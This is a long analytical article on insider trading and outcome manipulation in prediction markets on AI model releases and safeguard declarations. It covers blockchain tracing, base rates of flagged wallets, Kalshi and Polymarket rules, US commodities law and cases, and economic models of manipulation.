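A Polymarket trader keeps cryptocurrency in a wallet with a public address. Anyone can use the address to look up what the wallet bought, at what price and when. They can also see when the wallet first became active, where its deposits came from and where its winnings went.

Changing a username does not erase this history, and Compound AI found AlphaRaccoon's account again after its owner renamed it "0xafEe". The system also picked out another account, "yicici", that had made money in the same Google markets. Dubach thinks this suggests a coordinated network, but an unconnected trader who copied AlphaRaccoon's bets would have left much the same record. Money transfers between two wallets would be stronger evidence of a connection.

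Even when several accounts belong to one person, the reason may be innocent. In October 2024, four Polymarket accounts bet about $30 million on Donald Trump to win the US presidential election. Observers suspected that the accounts were linked and that the bets were an attempt to manipulate the price. Polymarket investigated and confirmed that a single French trader controlled all four accounts, but it found no evidence of attempted manipulation.

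The record does not include the trader's name. Dubach notes that Polymarket's international site lets people trade without proving who they are. But a trader who wants to spend the winnings usually has to convert them into ordinary money, often at an exchange that checks its customers' identities. One account turned $33,934 into $436,759 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, traced its winnings to mainstream US exchanges, which investigators can order to hand over customer records. (Prosecutors later charged a former special forces soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, over a bet on Maduro's removal, and Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, reported in October that a judge was considering whether it was insider trading.)

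The source of a trader's knowledge is even harder to establish. A wallet that buys at the right moment might belong to someone who read a confidential file, heard about it from a friend or made a good guess. *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov, 2026) points out that an insider can also pass information to an outsider and share the winnings privately. The wallet's owner would then have no visible tie to the company.

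Before the charges in the Google case, outsiders had already worked out that AlphaRaccoon had won 22 of 23 bets and made about $1.15 million, close to the prosecutors' figure. They described the betting as taking less than a day in early December, while prosecutors allege that it lasted seven weeks. Both could be roughly right if most of the money was bet at the end. The outsiders could not have learned about the alleged visits to Google's internal tool from the blockchain.

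### Why many flagged wallets are innocent

Insiders are probably rare among all traders, so even a good test for them will mostly flag other people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 wallets trade on a platform and 100 of them belong to insiders. A test that flags 60% of insider wallets and 0.5% of the rest would flag 60 insider wallets and about 500 others, so only about 11% of the flagged wallets would belong to insiders.

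The test in this example is 120 times as likely to flag an insider as anyone else, but other traders outnumber insiders by 999 to 1, so most flagged wallets would not belong to insiders. In a market with 1,000 wallets and 10 insiders, the same test would flag six insiders and about five other people, so a flagged wallet would be slightly more likely than not to belong to an insider. A cluster of suspicious wallets in one launch market is therefore stronger evidence of insider trading than the same number spread across all of Polymarket.

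Insiders probably make up a larger share of traders in some markets than in others. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) analyzed all of Polymarket's settled markets, focusing on long-shot bets, defined as bets of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less. These won 52% of the time in markets on military action, compared with 25% in politics and 14% overall. If prices had been accurate, no more than about 35% should have won.

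The Anti-Corruption Data Collective also compared outcomes by who determines them. More people know beforehand about a group's decision than about one person's, such as a president's choice of clothes, but one person can more easily manipulate the result. Inside knowledge is least likely in elections, because the public determines the outcome. As the Collective expected, the signs of insider trading were strongest for group decisions, where long shots won more often, more wallets had never lost, and winning bets clustered in the last hour. A model launch or a safeguard declaration is also a group decision that many people prepare, although the study did not measure AI markets separately.

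The 52% figure is good evidence that somebody in the military markets had inside information, but it is less useful for deciding which wallets to suspect. A single airstrike makes every bet that it would happen win, so a hundred winning bets may represent only a few independent successes. Some winners will also have copied other traders' bets. *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, from the same group, found that professional traders and automated wallets seem to follow the bets of likely insiders. Hours before the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, for example, a suspected insider bet on military action, and a bot and a high-volume trader followed with $200,000 and $100,000. Copying a public trade is legal, but the copies are nearly as well timed as the original, so the same tests can flag them.

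The group then tried a narrower profile. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* looks for wallets, which it calls "Orcas", that bet in few markets on very few topics and win more than 75% of their long shots. The profile picks out most of the notorious suspects from press reports, along with dozens of previously unreported wallets. This is encouraging, but most of the suspicions in those reports are unproven, so the matches do not show how often the profile is right.

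Luck alone will produce some wallets like this. Suppose that 10,000 people each place three unrelated bets at 30 cents, and that the prices are accurate. The chance of winning all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so about 270 people will have a perfect record without any inside knowledge. Someone who looks only at the winners' wallets could mistake their luck for skill or inside knowledge.

Another tool, Polysights, has about 24,000 users, and Dubach reports that roughly 85% of the trades it flagged won. That does not mean that 85% came from insiders. Trades made at an average of 85 cents a share would be expected to win 85% of the time anyway, so the figure is impressive only if the flagged traders paid much less.

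Investigators of stock trading can compare a suspicious day with the same stock's normal trading, or with similar companies. Ledgerwood and colleagues explain that this is difficult for event contracts because each is about a different event, many last only weeks or months, and the people who might have inside information change from one contract to the next. Complaints from traders who lost money don't solve the problem, because many of those traders will wrongly conclude that somebody cheated.

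Unusual trading may be easier to spot in markets on model releases than in most others. OpenAI releases models often enough for an analyst to compare trading before one launch with trading before the previous ten. A company's first declaration that a model has reached a new danger threshold has no such history, and trading on it may be too sparse to reveal a pattern.

Tests also miss some insiders. The rule used by Gomez-Cram and his co-authors covered only newly opened accounts, so it would have missed AlphaRaccoon, which had existed for more than a year before the alleged trading began. A search for long-shot bets would probably have found only part of the account's trading, because its average price was about 70 cents. An insider who uses an old account, makes some ordinary bets and buys shares that are already expensive gives up some profit but looks much less suspicious.

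### Matching a trader to a source

Building a case against a person from a suspicious wallet requires combining the trading record with information that isn't public. Polymarket does some of this work itself. By its own account, reported by Reuters in August 2026, the company looks for unusual activity using machine learning, blockchain analysis, trade-surveillance software, open-source research and outside services. Polymarket said it had referred more than 100 cases to law enforcement. A referral means the company thought a case worth investigating, and the total does not show how many cases involved AI developers or how many suspects turned out to be insiders.

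Kalshi has an advantage here because it verifies its customers' identities. In February 2026 it announced that a user had traded about $4,000 on markets about videos by the YouTube star MrBeast, with "near-perfect" success. The user was an editor at MrBeast's company, and Kalshi concluded that he "likely had access to material non-public information". Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and his employer fired him, as Fortune (2026) reported. The sums were smaller than in the GPT-5.2 episode, where the accounts' owners have not been publicly identified.

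An AI developer can check which employees opened a document and when, but it can't see who owns a wallet. If a bet on a safeguard declaration appeared the day after one engineer opened a restricted file, the timing would point to that engineer. If 200 people had received the same Risk Report a month before the bet, the company would have 200 suspects and would need to get the trader's name from the platform, an exchange or a court order.

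## Platform rules, United States law and the case for looser rules

An employee who bets on her company's announcement may break the platform's rules, her employer's rules and federal law, which don't all cover the same people. Kalshi's definition of an insider is much broader than the legal one. A developer that bet on its own plans could break a platform's rules without committing insider trading under federal law.

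### What the platforms prohibit

On Kalshi, three groups may not trade a contract, according to Kalshi's *Prohibited and Unlawful Trading Activity*:

- anyone who has, or is in a position to get, material non-public information, meaning information not yet public that would change the price if it were known;
- employees and affiliates of the "source agency", the organization whose information settles the contract;
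- anyone who decides the outcome or has any influence on it, direct or indirect.

In a market on an Anthropic safeguard declaration, the ban on trading by people with access would cover every employee entitled to read the full Risk Report, even those who never opened it. If the contract settled on Anthropic's own announcement, the source-agency ban would probably cover everyone who works there. Read literally, the ban on indirect influence would stop people who vote on Chatbot Arena from trading a contract on its rankings, though Kalshi seems very unlikely to enforce it that way.

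In March 2026 Polymarket clarified the rules for both its venues, a US exchange regulated by the CFTC and an international platform on the blockchain. Traders may not use confidential information if that would breach an existing duty of trust. They may not trade on a tip if they have reason to know that the person who gave it was barred from trading. They also may not trade if they have enough authority or influence to affect the outcome, or at the direction of someone who does, such as a chief executive.

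The main difference is that Polymarket's ban on using secrets depends on a duty, unlike Kalshi's. Polymarket US's *Market Integrity* gives the example of someone in a park near a stadium who overhears a rehearsal and learns how long the national anthem will last. That person may bet on it because they learned it lawfully and owe nobody confidentiality. By the same reasoning, a café customer who overheard two OpenAI engineers discussing a launch date could bet on that date on Polymarket. Kalshi's wording has no exception for such a person. A dancer who learned the halftime playlist after signing a confidentiality agreement could not bet on either platform, and a contractor testing an unreleased model is in much the same position.

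| Venue | Trading on secrets | Trading by people with influence | Identity checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Banned for anyone with access | Banned for any influence, direct or indirect | Before the first trade | Fines, loss of profits, suspension |
| Polymarket US | Banned if it breaches a duty or relies on an illegal tip | Banned if the influence is enough to affect the outcome | A November 2026 CFTC rule makes exchanges collect identity data | Fines, suspension, loss of trading rights |
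| Polymarket's international platform | Same as Polymarket US | Same as Polymarket US | Mostly voluntary; likelier for large traders | Wallet bans |

All three venues can also refer a trader to law enforcement.

These rules deter people much more when the platform knows who its customers are, as Kalshi does. When Kalshi's monitoring flags a trade and staff can't quickly rule out a false alarm, they freeze the account and usually interview its owner. If they find reasonable evidence of a violation, Kalshi sends a notice of charges, and the customer can settle or ask for a hearing before a disciplinary panel. Kalshi then reports the result to the CFTC. Polymarket US contracts with the National Futures Association, the futures industry's self-regulatory body, for help investigating and punishing violations.

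But most of Polymarket's trading takes place on the international platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). If Polymarket bans a trader's wallet there, the trader can open another. BeInCrypto's *Polymarket is Blocking VPN Access With KYC* reports that international users can still trade with only a wallet, although Polymarket now encourages voluntary identity checks and is more likely to demand them from large traders. The four accounts that together made $13,000 on the release of GPT-5.2 might have been too small to prompt an identity check.

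Kalshi also tries to stop some insiders before they trade. Its *Insider Trading Prohibitions* lists certain politicians, government officials, athletes and people connected with sports markets among those Kalshi screens when they open an account. The list doesn't mention AI developers' staff. Kalshi could screen them too if the developers supplied their names, but nobody outside a company can easily compile a list of the contractors and testers who have seen an unreleased model.

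Manifold and Metaculus can't fine an insider by taking back dollars won from other traders, because Manifold's users bet play money and Metaculus's users submit probabilities for points instead of trading. Metaculus does run some tournaments with cash prizes, which an insider could win unfairly. The duty to keep the company's secrets is probably the main constraint on an Anthropic engineer using either site.

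### What employers can add

OpenAI bans the use of its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, while Google's policies on confidentiality and ethics are more general. Employers can enforce such policies without proving a crime, as OpenAI did when it dismissed an employee.

To enforce a ban on betting with confidential information, an employer has to work out what the employee knew. A developer could avoid this problem by banning staff from all bets on its own products and decisions. This would also stop harmless bets by employees with no confidential information, but the company would only need to show that an employee had placed a bet. Neither policy covers outside testers, bankers and lawyers who may also have confidential information, so the developer would have to put similar terms in their contracts.

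Staff policies can also matter in court. According to Kalshi, judges deciding whether a trader owed a duty to the source of the trader's information typically look at laws, regulations, and any agreements or other understandings between the two. An employee who had signed a policy that mentioned prediction markets would struggle to argue that she thought her bets were allowed.

### When US law treats a trade as fraud

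The CFTC treats event contracts as swaps, a class of derivative covered by federal commodities law. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that the statutory definition of a swap covers payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A model launch easily fits this definition, and a safeguard declaration probably does too, since it can delay a launch or worry customers. But state gambling regulators and the platforms are still disputing in court whether event contracts are swaps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

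If the contract is a swap, section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act applies. It prohibits manipulative and deceptive schemes in connection with swaps, futures and commodities, and leaves the details to the CFTC. The CFTC supplied them in Rule 180.1. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, explain that the rule forbids people to do any of the following intentionally or recklessly:

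- use a fraudulent or deceptive device;
- make a materially false or misleading statement, or leave out something that makes a statement misleading;
- engage in conduct that operates as a fraud.

Under paragraph (b) of the rule, traders do not have to disclose non-public information merely because it might affect the price, unless silence would make something they have said misleading. This suits markets that exist partly to let businesses protect themselves against price changes. For example, an airline that has privately decided to add flights can buy jet fuel futures without first announcing its plans. An announcement might raise the price before the airline could buy.

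Trading on secret information is unlawful when the trader misappropriated it, meaning that the trader deceptively obtained or used it in breach of a duty to its source. The employee who buys YES at $0.20 has deceived her employer by secretly using its information for herself. Under this theory, the employer is the victim of the fraud, although the people who sold her the shares lose money on the trade.

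Stock market law goes further. Company insiders owe a duty to the company's shareholders, so an executive who buys shares on undisclosed good news deceives the shareholders who sell those shares. People who trade event contracts with an AI company's employee are usually strangers to the company, and nobody there owes them a comparable duty.

Kalshi says that anyone who calls insider trading on prediction markets legal is wrong. That is a fair warning to employees with access to company secrets, but it is too broad if "insider" means what Kalshi defines it to mean, because that definition includes people who owe no duty to anyone. Levin and colleagues note that some platforms appear to ban more insider trading than the CFTC or the Justice Department could pursue as unlawful.

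Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, whether or not the contract is a swap. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential business information can count as property under the wire fraud law, so someone who secretly uses it to make money may be defrauding the company.

### Applying the law to an employee, a friend and a developer

**The employee.** Suppose the employee has signed a confidentiality agreement and learns from a restricted document that her company will announce stronger safeguards next week. She buys YES shares without first telling anyone. This is close to a textbook case of misappropriation. Prosecutors would have to prove that she acted intentionally or recklessly and that she used confidential information. Proving that she used it could be difficult if there were strong public hints, as there were after Anthropic's stock market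 filing of November 2. An engineer who bet on November 3 might say that she had only read the filing.

An outside tester who had promised confidentiality would be in the same position as the employee, but the café customer would not, unless the customer had arranged the conversation or deceived anyone to hear it.

Suppose the employee doesn't trade but tells a friend, who then does. CFTC cases on tipping have involved an insider who passed on confidential information so that others could trade on it and share the benefits. Securities law on tipping is more developed. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court made the recipient's liability depend on whether the insider had breached a duty for personal benefit and whether the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. Courts would probably reason similarly about event contracts, since they have recognized that section 6(c)(1) and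 Rule 180.1 mirror the rules for securities.

A friend who agreed to split the winnings would therefore be in serious trouble. A roommate who noticed the employee canceling a vacation and guessed that a launch was near would be much safer, because the employee had not passed anything on. Polymarket would make a similar distinction under its own rules, while Kalshi's wording might cover the roommate as well.

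**The developer.** If OpenAI bought YES shares on its own release date, it would be using its own information, so it would not be breaching a duty to the source. It might even have a respectable reason to trade, since a developer that expected to lose revenue from a delayed launch could buy NO shares to offset part of the loss, much as the airline buys fuel futures. Under Rule 180.1(b), it would not have to tell the other side what it knew. But it would risk committing fraud if it publicly hinted at a delay while buying shares that paid out on an early release. Kalshi and Polymarket would both prohibit the developer from trading because it controls the outcome.

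A company's right to use its own information would not protect a chief executive who traded for personal profit. The launch plan belongs to the company, so the executive would owe the company the same kind of duty as any other employee.

Section 4c(a)(4) of the Commodity Exchange Act also prohibits federal employees and agents from disclosing, for personal gain, confidential government information that may affect the price of a commodity. Anyone who receives the information is prohibited from trading on it. Lawyers call this the "Eddie Murphy" rule, after an actor in *Trading Places*, a film with a similar scheme. The rule might apply to an official whom a developer had briefed about a dangerous model, but the government has rarely enforced it.

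### The first enforcement cases

On February 25, 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory about two cases in which Kalshi had disciplined customers. One involved a political candidate who had traded on his own race, and the other involved the editor at MrBeast's company, whom Kalshi had suspended and fined five times the amount he traded. The staff warned that the CFTC could also act against such traders.

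The editor's case is a useful model for AI developers because it involved ordinary company secrets and small bets. Kalshi could punish him without waiting for a court to decide whether he had committed fraud.

On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the CFTC charged Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, over his bet on Maduro's removal, accusing him of using classified information. The CFTC described the case as its first on insider trading involving event contracts. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, according to ABC News' *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026).

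Prosecutors would use the same legal theory against an AI company's employee, except that in this case the information came from the government. The theory could still fail in court. Law360's *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial* reports that the case has been described as "novel" and "complex". Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet* reports that Van Dyke asked the judge to dismiss the criminal charges and that the judge let the CFTC file arguments against dismissal. ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that, as of December 1, he was also fighting prosecutors' plan to try him in New York.

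A ruling that Rule 180.1 covers such bets would strengthen the case against any employee who trades on a secret launch date. If Van Dyke won because New York was the wrong place to try him, or because a jury doubted the evidence, AI developers' staff would learn very little from the outcome. The case against Spagnuolo is closer to their situation because it concerns a technology company's confidential data.

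### What the CFTC's new rules change

The CFTC spent 2026 rewriting its rules for prediction markets, but most of the changes concern which contracts an exchange may list, not who may trade them. Since 2000, exchanges have been able to list contracts without prior approval by certifying that the contracts comply with the law. According to the Congressional Research Service, exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, compared with about 1,600 in 2025.

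In March 2026 the CFTC published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking to seek public comment before drafting a rule. That month its staff also issued an advisory, which did not create new law. The staff reminded exchanges that they must not list contracts "readily susceptible to manipulation" and that Rule 180.1 already covers the misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty, as Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) explains.

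The June 10 proposal dealt with contracts that Congress had told the CFTC to scrutinize, which are those involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activities. The CFTC's 2011 rule banned the five named categories outright. Under the proposal, the CFTC would instead decide whether each contract was contrary to the public interest. Factors against a contract would include a particular risk that insiders would exploit material non-public information, a particular risk of manipulation, and unclear criteria for settling the contract.

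The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, 2026. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). A contract falls into a sensitive category only if it settles on an event in that category. A market on a model's release date would not qualify. A market on whether Anthropic will declare that a model could help people make biological weapons probably wouldn't either, because it would settle on the company's statement and not on an attack. The CFTC would then have no reason under this rule to weigh the risk of insider trading, however high that risk was. The exchange would still have to avoid listing contracts that are easy to manipulate.

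The CFTC's new reporting requirements for event contracts, approved on November 23, are less prominent but may do more about insiders. Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting begins on January 29, 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). The identity data should help investigators match a suspicious trade with a developer's staff list, but it will help much less with wallets on Polymarket's international platform.

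On December 3 the CFTC also proposed limits on advertising, influencer promotions and the use of credit cards to fund accounts. These would protect casual traders from some sales tactics, but not from better-informed opponents. Some members of Congress, including Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Ritchie Torres, want to go further and have introduced proposals to keep people out of prediction markets where they have a conflict of interest or material non-public information. Such a ban could cover people who owe no duty to the source of the information, as Kalshi's rules already do.

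### Hanson's case against uniform rules

Robin Hanson, the economist whose scoring rule many automated market makers use, has argued for looser insider rules. His paper *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007) is about stock market law and its effect on prediction markets that companies run for their own staff.

Hanson starts with what managers need to know, such as when a project will finish or whether a product will sell. Employees often know, but they have an incentive to withhold or distort the information because it gives them bargaining power inside the company. A market that rewards accurate bets could lead them to reveal it. The most valuable markets would cover the biggest decisions, such as mergers, new products and whether to replace the chief executive. It would make sense to let all employees take part, since nobody knows in advance who is best informed.

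Insider trading law makes internal prediction markets risky for a company with publicly traded shares. Everyone who can see the market's prices may have inside information about the company's stock, so the company would have to restrict their trading and prevent leaks. Managers have cited this as one reason for keeping the markets away from the most valuable topics. An AI developer that wanted its staff to forecast when a model would cross a danger threshold could have the same problem once its shares were publicly traded.

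Hanson doesn't deny that insider rules may have benefits. Some of the research he cites suggests that they encourage investment overall, while other research suggests that they lower the value of companies whose managers' interests diverge from the owners'. Executives and directors who reported their trades still earned excess returns of about 0.40% a month, so the rules had not removed insiders' advantage. He suggests four ways to allow more trading on information while protecting ordinary investors.

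The simplest option is to let each company choose its own rules on insider trading. A company could weigh what it would learn from insiders' trades against the risk of scaring away investors. Hanson saw little reason for a regulator to make this choice, though he thought leaving it to companies was politically infeasible.

Companies already have some of this choice over event contracts. Misappropriation depends on a breach of duty to the source, so a developer that openly allowed its staff to bet on launch dates would remove much of the basis for a fraud case against those employees. Polymarket's rule on confidential information would no longer stop them either, although its rule on influence would still cover anyone able to affect the date. Hanson's argument is weaker for safeguard declarations because they affect many people who own neither the company's shares nor event contracts. A company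 deciding whether its staff may bet on these declarations has little reason to consider how an early warning would help those people.

He would also **allow trades that leave the stock price unchanged**. An employee could bet on whether a launch would come on Tuesday or Thursday, if the day made no difference to the company's value. More complex combinations of bets could reveal other information while canceling out any effect on the stock price. This would protect people who buy the company's stock, but not the Kalshi traders who sold the employee her YES shares.

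If a company ran a private market for its staff, it could publish the stock price that the market implied and keep the other prices secret. Investors would know roughly what the staff thought the company was worth. Staff with access to the private market would have to declare their ordinary stock trades perhaps an hour in advance. The public would learn little about safety, though, because outsiders could not tell whether a 5% fall in the implied price meant that employees expected the next model to be dangerous or just unpopular.

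The remaining proposal is to **make well-informed traders announce their trades in advance**. Hanson would sort traders into an ordinary level and several better-informed levels. Traders would have to announce a specific trade before making it with someone at a lower level, and Hanson thought an hour's notice might be plenty. The better-informed levels could include hedge funds, university endowments and members of Congress as well as company insiders. These traders could learn whatever they liked, because the people they traded with would have had a warning.

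The rule would protect the other traders well. Without an announcement, the employee in the earlier example could push the price from $0.20 to $0.95 and make a profit of about $1,558. Suppose she must first announce that in an hour she will buy 4,000 YES shares, and people who read the notice push the price up to $0.80 before she can trade. If she then buys until the price reaches $0.95, she gets about 1,558 shares for $1,386, and her profit falls to $172. Most of the gain goes to the people who read the notice and bought first.

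But the announcement would reveal the secret. If other traders knew that a safety engineer at Anthropic planned to buy thousands of YES shares at one o'clock, they could guess the decision without waiting for the company's statement. The engineer would have breached her duty of confidentiality before buying anything, and an employer willing to let her post the notice might as well announce the decision. Telling only her employer would not solve the problem. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court reasoned that a trader who discloses a planned trade to the source of the information does not deceive that source, which would undercut a fraud case. But the employer could still forbid the trade, and almost certainly would if it wanted to keep the decision quiet.

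Hanson's rule would work better for well-informed people who are free to speak, such as an independent researcher who had spent weeks studying a developer's public filings. But the researcher would still have to disclose the conclusion an hour before trading, and could lose most of the profit that made the work worth doing.

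## When traders or developers control the outcome

Outcome manipulation means changing the event a market is betting on to profit from a position. Requiring traders to announce their bets in advance does little to stop a trader who can still change the event.

### How a developer can settle a question

The simplest way to control the outcome is to move a release date. Many of Polymarket's release contracts have a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern time. If a launch slips from the evening of the deadline to the next morning, YES shares pay nothing instead of $1, although most customers would hardly notice the delay.

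Developers also choose what to call their models, and some contracts depend on the name. Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket prices, gives the rules of one such contract. It covered a product "explicitly named Claude 5" or one that people recognized as the successor to Claude 4, and it excluded anything labeled Claude 4.5. On June 9 Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5, so traders had to consider whether the extra word mattered. Polymarket Explorer displays a contract on GPT-5.6 under which GPT-5.7 would count but GPT-6 would not, so OpenAI could have changed the result by choosing one name over the other for the same model. Another contract listed there, on the next "Mythos-class" model, accepts any model that Anthropic officially describes that way, so Anthropic could settle it with a phrase in a blog post.

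A company deciding when to declare safeguards can act early as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, or wait for more tests. Either choice may be defensible, because the evidence rarely shows exactly when a model crosses a threshold. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology but below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The outcome of a market on any of those ratings would have depended on OpenAI's own judgment.

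A company can also hold back the evidence until after the deadline. Strategy, a company that owns a large amount of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, 2026, and disclosed the sale on June 1. Polymarket had a contract on whether it would sell any by May 31, so the sale happened in time but the public proof came late. The Defiant (2026) reported that the contract had drawn more than $60 million in trading and that YES shares cost 12 cents while the dispute went to UMA's voters. A developer could cause the same dispute by running a decisive test before a contract's deadline and publishing the result after it.

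Finally, the company can rewrite the framework that a question cites, as Anthropic did when it stopped defining future safety levels by number.

These decisions usually have ordinary business reasons. A test fails, the marketing department prefers another name, or the safety team finds that a definition doesn't work. A decision that settles a market is outcome manipulation only if somebody changes it, or changes its timing, because of a position in that market. Manipulation and an ordinary decision can look identical from outside, so an investigator would want to know whether anyone with a say in the decision held shares in the market, when they bought them, and whether the company departed from an earlier plan. None of the accusations about AI developers described above involves anyone changing a launch or a declaration to win a bet.

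### What changing the outcome is worth

Someone who holds *N* YES shares and raises the event's probability by *d* gains *N* × *d* dollars on average. With 20,000 shares and a rise of 10 percentage points, the gain is $2,000. The same formula applies to someone who holds NO shares and lowers the event's probability. Acting is worthwhile for the trader if the gain outweighs the drawbacks, including the effort, the risk of punishment and any damage to things the trader cares about.

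The formula applies even to traders who never planned to influence the outcome. An engineer who bought 20,000 shares in January only because she thought a launch was likely has a $2,000 incentive to hurry the launch in June.

The company itself has little reason to care about $2,000. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at roughly $1 trillion, so a decision that changed that value by one part in a million would matter 500 times as much. A developer is very unlikely to move a major release for a bet of this size.

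An employee's calculation is different because the company bears most of the cost of a delay. Suppose the engineer has a 1% chance of getting caught and would lose $500,000 in future pay if the company fired her. Her expected loss is $5,000, which is more than the $2,000 she would gain. With 100,000 shares, she would gain $10,000 and come out ahead, unless she also cared about the launch or feared prosecution.

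A position of that size is hard to build in most of these markets. On Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?*, YES traded at 68 cents, with only $3,400 of visible orders. Even if all of those orders had been offers to sell YES at that price, a buyer could have bought only 5,000 shares, and making the release certain would have raised their expected value by $1,600. The June 23 version of the contract had 46 traders and about $3,000 of trading. On the "Claude 5" contract, however, where YES cost 17 cents in late April, the largest listed position was apparently about 21,100 shares, close to the size in the example.

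A few markets are much larger. A contract on whether a Claude Mythos model would be released by June 9 had $1.21 million in trading, according to Polymarket Explorer. Total trading overstates how many shares one person could buy, since the same shares can change hands repeatedly. But the Google engineer allegedly risked $2.75 million on search rankings, so large positions are possible when a subject is popular.

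The temptation is probably greatest when a small action close to the deadline has a large effect on the outcome. An employee who controls when a web page goes live might decide a contract by waiting an hour. If the launch would otherwise have had a 50% chance of meeting the deadline, *d* is 50 points, and 20,000 shares give her a $10,000 incentive to wait or hurry. She also has a much better excuse than someone who delays a launch by a month.

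### When every trader can help or hinder

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market in which traders can influence the result. They all work for one company and bet on whether it will finish a project by a deadline. They start with different opinions about the project's chances, and each has some private information, which the others can infer from the price. Each trader chooses how many shares to hold and how much effort to put into helping or hindering the project. Effort is burdensome, and each additional unit is more so than the last.

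In equilibrium, everyone who bets on success works toward it, and everyone who bets on failure works against it. Some of this effort is wasted because the two sides partly cancel each other out.

They usually don't cancel out completely, however. Suppose two traders are equally risk-averse and the price is $0.20. If the optimist puts the chance of success at 40%, the market balances when the pessimist puts it at about 8.6%. In the model, how hard each trader pushes depends on the gap between their estimate and the price. The gap is 20 points for the optimist and about 11 for the pessimist, so the optimist pushes harder and the project becomes somewhat likelier to succeed. At prices above $0.50, the pessimist pushes harder. The net effect moves the chance of success toward 50%, but never past it.

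This happens because the same effort changes a probability near 50% more than one near zero. An effort that raises the odds by a tenth moves the optimist's 40% to 42.3%, while an equal effort to lower the odds moves the pessimist's 8.6% only to 7.9%.

The price in this model is still a sensible probability, because it reflects the manipulation as well as the traders' information. A manager learns something about the project from the price, but opening the market has also changed the project's chances. Ottaviani and Sørensen's result depends on traders whose appetite for risk doesn't change as they get richer, and they expected the price to be biased under more general assumptions. They also assumed that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which they admitted might be unrealistic.

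Delaying an AI launch and speeding it up are less symmetrical than they are for the project in the theoretical model. One engineer can delay a launch by holding up a safety test, but can rarely bring it forward by working all weekend if other teams haven't finished. Employees who hold NO shares on a release date therefore seem a bigger danger than those who hold YES shares.

### How two traders can rig a market without speaking

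In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), Chakraborty and Das studied traders who know that their bets move the price. They extended the analysis in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), whose examples include a market on a product's release date.

The model has two players, Alice and Bob, who each control half of the outcome. In the release example, each privately knows whether he or she can finish a part of the work on time. Alice trades first, with an automated market maker whose price starts at $0.50. Bob can trade after her, but there is some chance he won't take part. Each then either finishes on time or doesn't. A share pays $1 if both do, $0.50 if one does and nothing if neither does. Bob acts honestly on his private information unless he has traded, in which case he does whatever makes him the most money.

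Alice always acts in line with her bet. She does her work on time if she raised the price and doesn't if she lowered it. Bob can see the price, so he knows what she will do.

Suppose the market uses the logarithmic scoring rule with b = 1,000, as in the earlier example, and Alice has raised the price to $0.70. If Bob does his part, shares will pay $1, and he can earn about $357 by pushing the price up to nearly $1. If he doesn't, shares will pay $0.50, and he can earn only about $87 by pushing the price down to $0.50. He therefore does his part. If Alice had raised the price to $0.90, he would earn about $105 by doing his part and about $511 by failing to do it. The two choices are equally profitable at $0.80.

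If Alice thinks Bob is likely to trade, her best plan is to raise the price to exactly $0.80, or lower it to $0.20 if she is betting on failure. Bob then moves the price the rest of the way and acts as she does. They can do this without discussing it. Alice earns $470 and Bob earns $223, for a total of $693, which is the most the market's operator can lose. Under two other common scoring rules, Alice's share is 75% or 78% instead of 68%.

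The price Alice sets in this equilibrium gives almost no information about whether the work could have been finished on time, but after Bob trades, the final price matches the outcome exactly. A researcher who judged the market only by comparing final prices with outcomes would give it a perfect score.

A more informative equilibrium exists if Bob is very unlikely to trade. Alice then has to estimate what an honest Bob will do, and she sets the price at her true expectation of the outcome. Under mild conditions, an observer can work out her private information from that price. In two examples with the logarithmic rule, the price became informative only when the chance that Bob wouldn't trade was above 83% in one and above 96% in the other, depending on Alice's beliefs about his information.

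Chakraborty and Das chose a bad case. Their players pay nothing for sabotage and have no employer to punish them, unlike the traders in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, who bear the cost of their efforts. When Chakraborty and Das added other people who affected the outcome but didn't trade, Bob's trades could reveal some of his private information even when Alice's didn't. A launch that depends on hundreds of engineers is probably less vulnerable for this reason. A safeguard declaration that depends on a chief executive and one other officer is more like the two-player game, although both would risk far more than a few hundred dollars by manipulating the outcome.

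### Politicians who bet on themselves

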